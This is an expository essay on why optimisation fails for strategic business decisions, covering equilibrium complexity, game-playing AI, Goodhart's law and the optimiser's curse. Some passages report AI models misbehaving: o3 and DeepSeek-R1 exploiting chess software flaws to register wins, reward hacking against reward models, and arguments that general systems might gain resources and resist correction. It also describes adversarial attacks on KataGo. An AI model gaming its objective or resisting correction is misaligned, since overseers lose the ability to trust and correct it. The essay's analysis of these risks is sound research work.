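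The guarantee no longer holds when the payoffs don't sum to zero. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of Ann's forms an equilibrium with any of Ben's, so she doesn't need to know which equilibrium he is playing. In the yard game, each company can pick a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium and both can still end up with nothing, because one is in the north and the other in the south. The guarantee also fails with three or more players, even in poker, where the winnings do sum to zero, because two players can play in a way that hurts the third. Even where the guarantee holds, an equilibrium strategy can miss available winnings. If Ben shows heads every time, Ann could win a pound a round by noticing, but her coin tosses earn her nothing on average.

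The theorem does not apply to the depot decision, because the firm may have several rivals, a price war would cost every firm involved money, and a merger could enrich both parties.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, an optimiser might still look for an equilibrium and recommend the firm's part in it. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium. But Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that his proof doesn't show how to find one. It relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous way of moving the points of a solid ball around inside that ball leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem doesn't identify that point. Nash's version moves strategies instead of points, shifting each player's strategy a little towards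 options that would give that player a better result. If a set of strategies doesn't move, no player can do better by changing only their own, so it is an equilibrium.

Daskalakis and his co-authors showed that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, so a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A typical PPAD problem has an enormous number of points joined into paths, and a program that starts at the end of one path has to find another end. There must be one, since a path can't have only one end, but the program may have to pass through a huge number of points to reach it. By the time the journal version appeared in 2009, researchers had proposed many algorithms for finding equilibria, but none was known to run in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.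 In lecture slides published by the Fondation Hadamard (2017), Daskalakis lists later proofs that the difficulty remains with only two players, and even in games that are almost zero-sum.

These results apply to the worst cases as games get large. Anyone can solve the yard game in a few seconds, and many large games have structure that makes them easier than the worst case. But the results make it unlikely that a general-purpose solver could handle any competitive situation a firm gave it.

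They also cast doubt on the common shortcut of assuming that competitors are already in equilibrium and optimising against that. An early version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* opens with the question of how long economic agents take to converge to an equilibrium, and gives evidence that in some games it takes "prohibitively long". If firms always reached equilibrium quickly, simulating their adjustments to one another on a computer would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, and nobody has found one.

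### Learning what the other agent will do

A firm that can't deduce its rival's strategy might learn it by watching. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work when players repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to those beliefs. If every player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using, then the players eventually predict one another almost perfectly and play close to an equilibrium.

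A player can't meet this condition by giving a little probability to every strategy, because there are too many possible strategies for any set of beliefs to cope with all of them. For every method of prediction, there is an opponent who does the opposite of what it predicts. The beliefs therefore have to favour some strategies over others. Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that in many games, if the players' beliefs are even-handed in a certain sense, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

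Suppose Ann believes that Ben's choice of heads or tails depends in some way on the last five rounds. She can work out any rule of that sort and beat it, but a strategy that does this is more complicated than any she considered possible for Ben. If Ben has the same kind of beliefs about her, each has ruled out what the other is doing. Assuming a memory of fifty rounds instead of five doesn't help, because the best response becomes more complex too. Ann could toss her coin and avoid losing, but as Nachbar (1996) remarks in the working version, avoiding a bad result is different from optimising. If she really believed that Ben followed a simple rule, she would expect to win more by working it out. Nachbar also notes that prediction may still succeed in a particular case, and that the theorem shows only that caution and optimisation together can't ensure it.

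In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) dropped the assumptions about beliefs altogether. They changed matching pennies so that the players win treats instead of money. If both show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Ben shows tails, she buys him a Coke, and if Ann shows tails and Ben shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

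After ten rounds Ben has alternated perfectly and is due to show tails. Ann therefore plans to show tails. But if Ben is good at predicting Ann, he foresees this and shows heads, and her forecast is wrong. The same happens to any forecast that leads either of them to a definite choice. Both can be right only if at least one of them is about to choose at random and the other expects it. A strictly rational player, though, has a reason to choose at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. If Ben thinks that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127, his tastes have to satisfy

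$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

His tastes were fixed before the first round and could have been anything within some range, so the chance that they fit this equation exactly is zero. At least one of the two players must therefore be predicting badly. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead, and prove that in some games at least one player never learns to predict, whatever method the players use. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* says the errors happen "a positive fraction of the time", a weaker claim than the manuscript's "almost every time period".

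An outside observer may still find the game predictable on average. If Ann and Ben each respond to how often the other has shown heads so far, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium ones, even though neither can forecast the next round. The proof also depends on strict rationality. The contradiction doesn't arise if players choose at random when two options are *nearly* equal, and the designers of game-playing programs build in something like this. But the assumption that players don't know each other's payoffs fits business well. The haulage firm doesn't know how much profit its rival's owner would give up to gain market share or retire early.

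Coordination is much easier to learn. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies to Nachbar that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not all possible play, and shows that they can do so in an important class of games that includes coordination games. If the two hauliers chose yards every year and both happened to go north once, each would then expect the other to return, and by acting on that expectation they would make it true. In matching pennies, a forecast stops being true once players act on it, but Ann can manage without one. The firm does need a forecast in the yard game, and repetition would soon provide it. The difficult case is a one-off game that mixes conflict with common interests. The depot decision is a game of this kind, unlike hourly price-setting.

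### A formal solution and its assumptions

After Kalai and Lehrer, theorists looked for a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set has to include the best responses to beliefs about the set itself, and for a long time theorists knew only toy examples. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The set consists of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to the set, the best response falls outside it.

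Leike and his co-authors constructed a set that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, together with the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. They use an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can use the oracle to check whether a given program, possibly itself, would output 1 on a given input with a probability greater than $p$. A program could therefore check which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly $p$. For this program and $p = 1/2$, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and the answer is consistent. Ann escapes Ben in much the same way. With such an oracle, a player can work out the best response to opponents who are consulting the oracle about her, and her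 strategy remains within the set.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar device for agents that model themselves as part of the world they predict.

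The solution assumes a reflective oracle, which no program can compute exactly. A program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can't determine when they have settled. The solution also assumes that all the players use the same oracle, which in effect picks one consistent set of expectations for everybody. In the yard game, a shared oracle would simply give the two hauliers the common expectation they lacked.

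Players who don't know the rules of the game also need to experiment. Leike and his co-authors give an example with matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The player who wins on a match wins two rounds in three. Both could do better, but each began with a strong belief that any change would leave it with nothing from then on, so neither experiments. Neshenko and Ryall's firms stay at low output for much the same reason. Thompson sampling solves this by having a player pick one theory at random according to its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. Players who do this end up close to an equilibrium in any game that a computer can simulate. But the theorem compares a player's prospects with the best still open to it from its current position, so a firm that had bankrupted itself in an early experiment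 would count as playing perfectly from then on. Leike and his co-authors call their solution "purely theoretical".

### Poker, Stratego and Generals.io

Programs have nevertheless beaten the best people at games with hidden information, bluffing and more than two players. Their designers found methods that work in particular games, but didn't overcome the theoretical limits in general. These methods mostly rely on self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies of itself.

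Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It trained by playing against itself for eight days on one 64-core server, gradually shifting towards the choices it would have gained most by making more often. During a match it searched a few moves ahead, allowing for each opponent to switch between several styles of play for the rest of the hand. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), which is a large margin among professionals. There was no theoretical guarantee of this result, because an equilibrium strategy can lose on average in a six-player game. Poker's ban on collusion probably helped, since alliances are a large part of what makes other games with many players hard.

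The methods behind the poker programs don't extend to games where much more is hidden. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, a player can choose from more than $10^{33}$ arrangements. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) present DeepNash, a system they built at great expense. It reached the top three on an internet platform for Stratego but did not overtake the best humans.

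Sokota and his colleagues trained their Stratego program, Ataraxos, through self-play. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle between strategies, because each one can be beaten by another. To reduce this cycling, they rewarded the program strongly for staying unpredictable early in training, while it was changing quickly, and then reduced both the reward and the size of the changes together. They also trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses that network to generate possible arrangements of those pieces and plays out its candidate moves up to 40 moves deep. It then raises the probability of the candidates that turn out well and picks one at random according to the new probabilities. The main training run took a week on 16 graphics processors and covered 163 million games. Its computing cost was about one five-hundredth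 of DeepNash's.

Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win, so he had time and reason to look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of their 40 games against the program. The same techniques set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In the usual Hanabi test, however, copies of one program play together, so they share conventions from the start.

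Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar success in an online war game. Two players move simultaneously every half second, expanding their armies across a grid and trying to capture each other's base. Each sees only the squares next to their own territory. The program learned from scratch, using only wins and losses, and trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public one-against-one ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

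Straka and his colleagues also looked inside the network and found a component that seems to track where the enemy base might be. After first contact, but before the base was visible, this component's attention peaked on the right part of the map on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Nobody had programmed the network to do this, but the researchers did not establish that the component affects the network's choice of moves. Their simulator also supports team and free-for-all versions of the game, but they trained the network only on the two-player version and left the others for future work. The record therefore comes from a zero-sum game, where minimax applies.

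### Diplomacy, where players need allies

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to the depot decision. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret, and they are free to break their promises. Players need allies to do well, so they have to know what the others expect, as in the yard game. Strategies that a program develops only by playing against itself can be useless here, because human players follow different conventions.

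A team at Meta therefore trained its program Cicero (2022) partly on records of human games. A language model wrote the messages, while a separate planning component chose the moves after predicting what each player would do given the conversation so far. In 40 games against 82 people in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

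Cicero won mainly by making better moves, not by talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people and studied the messages as well as the moves. They confirm that Cicero wins most games, but find that it "has not mastered the nuances of communication and persuasion". They argue that a system that had mastered them would keep its words consistent with its actions and could use conversation to persuade, deceive and negotiate. This finding concerns a program from 2022, and language models have improved enormously since, but it makes Cicero's results weaker evidence about negotiation than they first appear.

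### Beating a superhuman program by playing badly

The strongest evidence against trusting such systems comes from Go, a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, where self-play should work best. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it mostly avoided the prediction problem that Ann and Ben face.

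The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Ordinary amateurs, however, beat the adversary. A Go player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The adversary wins by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

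Human experts also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several leading programs with it. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, named after one of the researchers, a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club level, had also reported success.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of training games from positions that contained rings. For the second, the researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the design of KataGo's network. They then trained new attackers against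 each of the three. The table's figure for the December 2023 network at its deeper setting comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
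| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence lost a large share of its games to an opponent trained specifically against it, but the rows don't show which defence is best because they involve different attackers. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. These variations look trivial to a human, and anyone who can defend against one can defend against the rest. One attacker found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did less well against deeper search.

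### Is self-play at fault?

In a comment under the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, said he suspected that the weakness came from a combination of network design and too little data. He thought the network had probably learned to judge whether a group is safe with a shortcut that passes information from stone to stone. The shortcut works in more than 99.9% of cases, but large rings are among the exceptions, and they hardly ever came up in training. After two months of training that included ring positions, the network's judgements had changed dramatically and were still improving. But most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture, and he thought the program was "probably still quite exploitable" by someone who set the trap earlier.

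The vision transformer has a different design but the same weakness, which is evidence against the first half of this explanation. Lack of data could still be a cause, because the transformer also learned from games against itself. Self-play produces this lack of data, since a program that never builds rings never plays against an opponent that does. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only one opponent, with the program's own strength and habits, may discourage exploration and leave such errors uncorrected.

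In theory this shouldn't happen, because idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and an equilibrium strategy has no weakness to exploit. But real training covers only a tiny part of a game like Go, and a program can lose its defence against a strategy it no longer faces. Straka and colleagues reduce this forgetting by using an average of roughly the last thousand versions of their network instead of the latest one. Over most of the training, the average was about 65 rating points stronger, enough to win about 59% of games against the latest version. They suspect it retains the ability to deal with opponents that the latest version no longer faces.

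More training closes each gap once somebody has found it. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary every time, and in the nine-round experiment each defender soon beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, so a more efficient search might eventually leave no attacks to find. Tseng and colleagues also recommend training against a varied population of opponents, or aiming directly at equilibrium, as DeepNash's method did. Niemeijer's defeat gives some hope for the equilibrium approach, although a man playing 20 games is far less likely to find a flaw than a program that can practise against a frozen copy of the system for weeks.

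The weakness is therefore best understood as a gap in what self-play explores. Users can narrow this gap but can't measure it from the program's ordinary results. KataGo, for example, had a superhuman record before anyone noticed its weakness with rings of stones. Go players might discover such a gap by losing a game, but a firm might discover one when a competitor ruins it. Competitors don't usually have a copy of the firm's software to practise on, but they would if they had bought it from the same supplier.

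### What the rules of a game provide

These results show that optimisation systems can bluff, cope with hidden information and handle more than one opponent. Ataraxos does the first two better than any human for a few thousand dollars, and Pluribus beat five professionals at once. But each system started with a complete list of legal moves, exact rules for what every move does, and a score everyone agreed on. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge this condition. They think their methods bring practical AI within reach for strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". The Generals.io simulator, for example, can play more than 40 million turns a second.

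A programmer could write a simulator for the depot decision, but would have to invent the rival's motives. Suppose that building the depot will earn the firm 8 million if the rival leaves its prices alone, and lose it 3 million if the rival cuts them. The rival would earn 5 million by leaving its prices alone and 3 million by cutting them. If the rival's owner cares only about profit, she will leave them alone, so the firm should build. If she would give up to 2.5 million to punish a newcomer, she will cut them, so the firm should stay out. A program can solve either version instantly, but choosing between them takes knowledge of the owner. Self-play can't provide that knowledge, because somebody would still have to specify what the rival wants before a copy of the firm's system could play its part. This problem doesn't arise in Go or Stratego, where the opponent is known to want to win.

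The rival can also do things that aren't in the simulator. She could lobby for the lorry ban, buy the land next to the depot or offer the firm's best manager a job, whereas Stratego players can only make the moves the rules allow. Diplomacy players have some of this freedom in the messages they send, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero was weakest in that part of the game.

Somebody also has to invent the firm's own payoffs, for example by deciding that a successful depot is worth 8 million to owners who care about family control and redundancies as well, whereas for a Go program the rules determine who has won.

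## Pursuing goals that cannot be fully written down

The haulage firm's owners may agree on what they want but have no way to measure it. If they want loyal customers, for instance, they can only count repeat orders, which are a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. They may also disagree about the goal, as when one sister wants higher dividends and the other wants no redundancies. Or their goal may change while they are deciding, as when one owner sees the depot plans and decides she would rather sell the firm. Better data would help them measure loyalty, but it wouldn't settle the sisters' argument, and no survey taken before the plans existed could have found the wish to sell.

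A program can still make a disagreement clearer. Suppose that building the depot would earn £8 million and make 30 people redundant, while renting would earn £5 million and make 5 people redundant. If the sisters count each redundancy as a loss of £50,000, building is better, at £6.5 million against £4.75 million. If they count it as £200,000, renting is better, at £4 million against £2 million. A program can instantly calculate that the answer changes at £120,000, but it can't work out from these figures whether the sisters should value a redundancy above or below that.

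### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) used "wicked" for public problems whose goals are unsettled in these last two ways. The regional government considering a lorry ban faces a wicked problem. It could describe the trouble as dirty air, dangerous streets or a shortage of ring roads, and each description points to a different remedy. It has no complete list of remedies and no test for when to stop. It can't try out a ban without affecting the people who live and work in the region. The debate may also change the aim, since residents who began by complaining about noise may end up wanting a different kind of town centre.

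Rittel and Webber argue that in a society with many competing values, "it makes no sense to talk about 'optimal solutions' to social problems" unless somebody first imposes severe qualifications. A government that tells a program to minimise average journey times imposes one that favours drivers. The depot is a less wicked problem than the ban because the firm's owners have the legal right to decide, and its accounts will eventually provide a partial test of the result. The owners can settle their disagreement by voting, but that won't make the winning plan optimal.

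*can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, a blog post by a teacher of public policy, separates the lack of knowledge in such problems from the conflict of values and the question of who has the right to decide. A large enough model of society might supply much of the knowledge. The post also compares AI to a market or a body of law, which is built from many people's contributions and does deal with disagreements about values. The comparison is fair, but people who lose in court or in an election can appeal or vote again, and a program with fixed weights gives them no such chance. The post predicts that people may accept AI's answers to wicked problems simply because they are quick and cheap.

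### The optimiser's curse

Even a firm that measures the right thing will tend to be disappointed. Suppose it is choosing among ten depot sites, each truly worth 5 million pounds, and consultants estimate each site's value with an independent random error of about 1 million (its standard deviation). The estimates are right on average. But the firm picks the site with the highest estimate, and the highest of the ten averages 6.54 million. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. If $F(e)$ is the chance that one error is at most $e$, then

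$$\Pr(\text{largest of ten errors} \le e) = F(e)^{10}.$$

A single error has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5 million, but the chance that all ten are below it is only about 50%. With three sites instead of ten, the average overestimate is 0.85 million.

This happens even when the sites differ in true value. The chosen site's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the site that is truly best, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best site's, which averages zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this proof. Real differences between the sites make the curse milder, however. For three sites whose true values lie 1 million apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 million, and the firm picks the best site 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 million because of a simulation error, which *Correction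 to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects.) The curse is also milder when the estimates share an error, such as a bad forecast of fuel prices that raises every site's estimate alike.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the firm would have expected without it. If comparable sites are worth $\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then (for normal distributions) the corrected estimate is

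$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu).$$

Suppose $\mu = 5$ and $\tau = 1$, both in millions. The consultants value a familiar site at 6 million with $\sigma = 0.5$, and this estimate shrinks to 5.8 million. They value an obscure site at 7 million with $\sigma = 2$, and this estimate shrinks to 5.4 million, so the firm should buy the familiar site. For the ten identical sites, $\tau$ is zero, so every estimate shrinks to 5 million and there is no disappointment.

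Ben-Haim objects that the firm needs a source for $\mu$ and $\tau$. A firm that builds one depot in ten years has to guess them, whereas an organisation that runs many experiments can estimate them from its own results. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) designs its method for the latter case.

Shrinking doesn't help if the consultants have estimated the wrong quantity. They may have forecast profit over three years when the owners care about what the firm will be like in thirty. Even perfect forecasts of three-year profit wouldn't help these owners. Shrinking moves every forecast towards the average three-year profit, and if the forecasts are equally noisy, it leaves their order unchanged.

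### Why pushing a proxy harder can backfire

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

It can hold even when the measurement is exact. Suppose each driver works ten hours a day and spends $h$ of them on deliveries, leaving $10-h$ for checking the lorry and dealing with complaints. The firm measures only $h$, but the day is really worth $h(10-h)$. If drivers now spend two hours on deliveries, the day is worth 16. A manager who makes small improvements will raise $h$ to three, four and then five, where the day is worth 25, and the measure and the goal rise together. A program that maximises $h$ sets it to ten, and the day is worth nothing. (A manager judged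 only on the depot's own figures may also push costs onto other departments.)

Something similar happens when developers train language models against a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared a reward model's scores with those of a more reliable judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that pushing up the reward model's score eventually lowered the judge's score. This happened both in training and when they generated many answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation leads to kinds of answers that the reward model has rarely seen and scores unreliably.

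How soon this happens depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. They then look at only the options with the highest $M$. If extreme errors are common compared with extremely good options, the top scores come mostly from errors. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $M$ and $G$ over all options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in such cases it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

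$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

When a proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99, a firm can safely use it to select the top 14% of options, but no smaller a share. Safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. If both the goal and the proxy's error follow a normal distribution, however, in which extremes are very rare, the rough limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about the top two options in a hundred billion. A firm that knows only that its proxy correlates well with its goal therefore doesn't know how selective it can safely be.

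### A principled limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Its premise is that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because no network can represent every possible behaviour, the training data are finite, and the search stops before it finds the best settings. These reasons are true, but they show only that the error isn't zero. A route planner whose routes are a few seconds too long also fails to satisfy its objective perfectly. Stopping a search early can even protect the goal, as it did for the manager who stopped at five hours, and the paper itself recommends early stopping.

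Maier and colleagues next argue that the objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can translate human preferences completely into mathematics. This is convincing for strategic decisions but not for every task, since the rules of chess define a win. Even in chess, though, the system's options must be limited. They cite experiments in which the language models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a strong chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. An ordinary chess program can't do this, because it searches only over legal moves.

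The weakest step is the claim that harmful over-optimisation is a "plausible default". Maier and colleagues reason that a proxy for something as complex as human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions and will probably take more extreme values than the goal. But the theorems behind this cover only particular distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when the goal and error are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising however high the measure goes, a case they call benign. They also construct an example in which the size of the error depends on the goal, and there the goal collapses faster when extreme errors are less common. Comparing how extreme the goal and error can get therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024),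 in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two reward models and found scores consistent with few extreme errors, though they warn that future models may differ. Uncertainty about how the errors behave justifies caution, but isn't evidence that over-optimisation will be harmful.

The final premise is that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal. Developers can still look for it as they go by asking people to judge samples of the output, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends. This works for a chatbot's answers but works badly for a depot, because the results come too late to undo the decision. The premise also makes the conclusion hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a given limit falls short of an unknown breaking point.

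*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) strengthens the case for a limit. It states conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective, scored only on outcomes, will bring about a catastrophe, because specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the right limit on capability produces valuable results. In the paper's example, a program that maintains an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random. The result doesn't cover people who revise the objective as they learn, but revision is of little use after an irreversible decision.

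Narrowness is one such limit. A program that ranks ten depot sites by a poor proxy can do no worse than recommend the worst site on the list. The argument of Maier and colleagues is much stronger for a general system that can invent its own options and act on them. They add the premise that many different goals would give such a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction, and they conclude that people would lose control of it.

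### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that no amount of training or computing power can make an optimiser responsive to norms. On this view, a system governed by a norm must treat some actions as forbidden whatever the benefit, and must be able to stop when it is about to take one. An optimiser converts every value into a single score and always picks the option with the highest score. Even if accuracy is normally worth 100 points and pleasing the user 10, it will give up accuracy when the value of pleasing the user rises to 101.

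However, programmers can remove forbidden options before the search begins. A route planner, for example, excludes driving the wrong way down a one-way street, however much time it would save. Sarma calls this external management and points out that no finite list of rules covers every new situation. That is a good reason not to rely on such lists in strategy, but a firm can still make an optimiser respect the boundaries the firm has thought of. Sarma also contrasts a pilot, who stops trusting contradictory instruments, with an autopilot that carries on regardless. But real autopilots can disconnect when their instruments disagree, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009 after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The crew then stalled the aircraft.

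A deeper problem is Sarma's premise that maximising an objective determines everything a language model does. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model almost never maximises its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser implies that a program found by search during training does not necessarily perform a search when it runs. Sarma's argument therefore fits an idealised maximiser better than the language models it is mainly about. Sarma answers the objection that people optimise too by saying that they can suspend their pursuit of a target when it crosses a line, even if they often fail to.

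### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried about how this would affect society as a whole. He observed that trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way how to help Bob work out whether he should. If AI makes the first task much easier and the second only a little easier, institutions will become very good at reducing reported crime and raising recorded profits, whether or not people are safer or better off. Because the figures would keep improving, there might be no obvious moment to object.

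One answer is that people replace bad proxies. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of systems exploiting their objectives are harmless and that designers can usually fix them. But people have to notice the damage first, and noticing it takes longest for the goals that are hardest to measure. Another answer is that language models, because they learned from human judgements, can now follow requests that nobody could turn into a formula, such as writing a tactful letter. This has made the worry less pressing than it seemed in 2019. But human approval is also a proxy, and Sarma cites studies in which models trained on it agreed with users' false statements.

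Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, from another essay of the same year, is more hopeful. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which players take turns to place stones and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, so the second player can't have one. Christiano assumes that people could copy whatever strategy an AI with alien goals might use to gain influence over the long-term future, and that with similar resources they could gain about as much. Under this assumption, if a rival's software pursues only growth, the haulage firm could grow just as fast. Its owners could put off writing down their goal until later, because money and land are useful for almost anything.

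Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail. It fails if AI is better at serving the rival's simple goal than the owners' complicated one, which is the measurement worry again. It can also fail because people are easier to manipulate or physically harm than software, or because a rival that cares about nothing but its goal can make more credible threats. The owners also care about what happens along the way. If they sack half the workforce to pay for growth, they can't later restore the lost years of employment, and if they sell the family's majority share, they may never recover it.

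### Aiming for good enough

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time and take the first that qualifies, rather than maximising. He called this satisficing. The firm might want a site that costs less than £6 million, lies within ten minutes of a motorway and has room for 40 lorries. It visits sites in turn and buys the first that meets all three conditions. The owners don't have to say how much extra driving time they would accept to save a million pounds, or list every site in the region.

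Satisficing reduces the error from selecting on a proxy only if the standard is modest. Suppose again that every site is worth 5 million and the estimates have errors of about 1 million. A firm that accepts the first site with an estimate above 5 million overrates it by 0.8 million on average, about half as much as the firm that picked the best of ten. If it holds out for 6.5 million, it will look at about fifteen sites on average and overrate its choice by an average of 1.94 million, which is worse than picking the best of ten. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for cases where extreme errors are common. As the threshold rises, the options that pass it end up no better on average than options chosen without the score.

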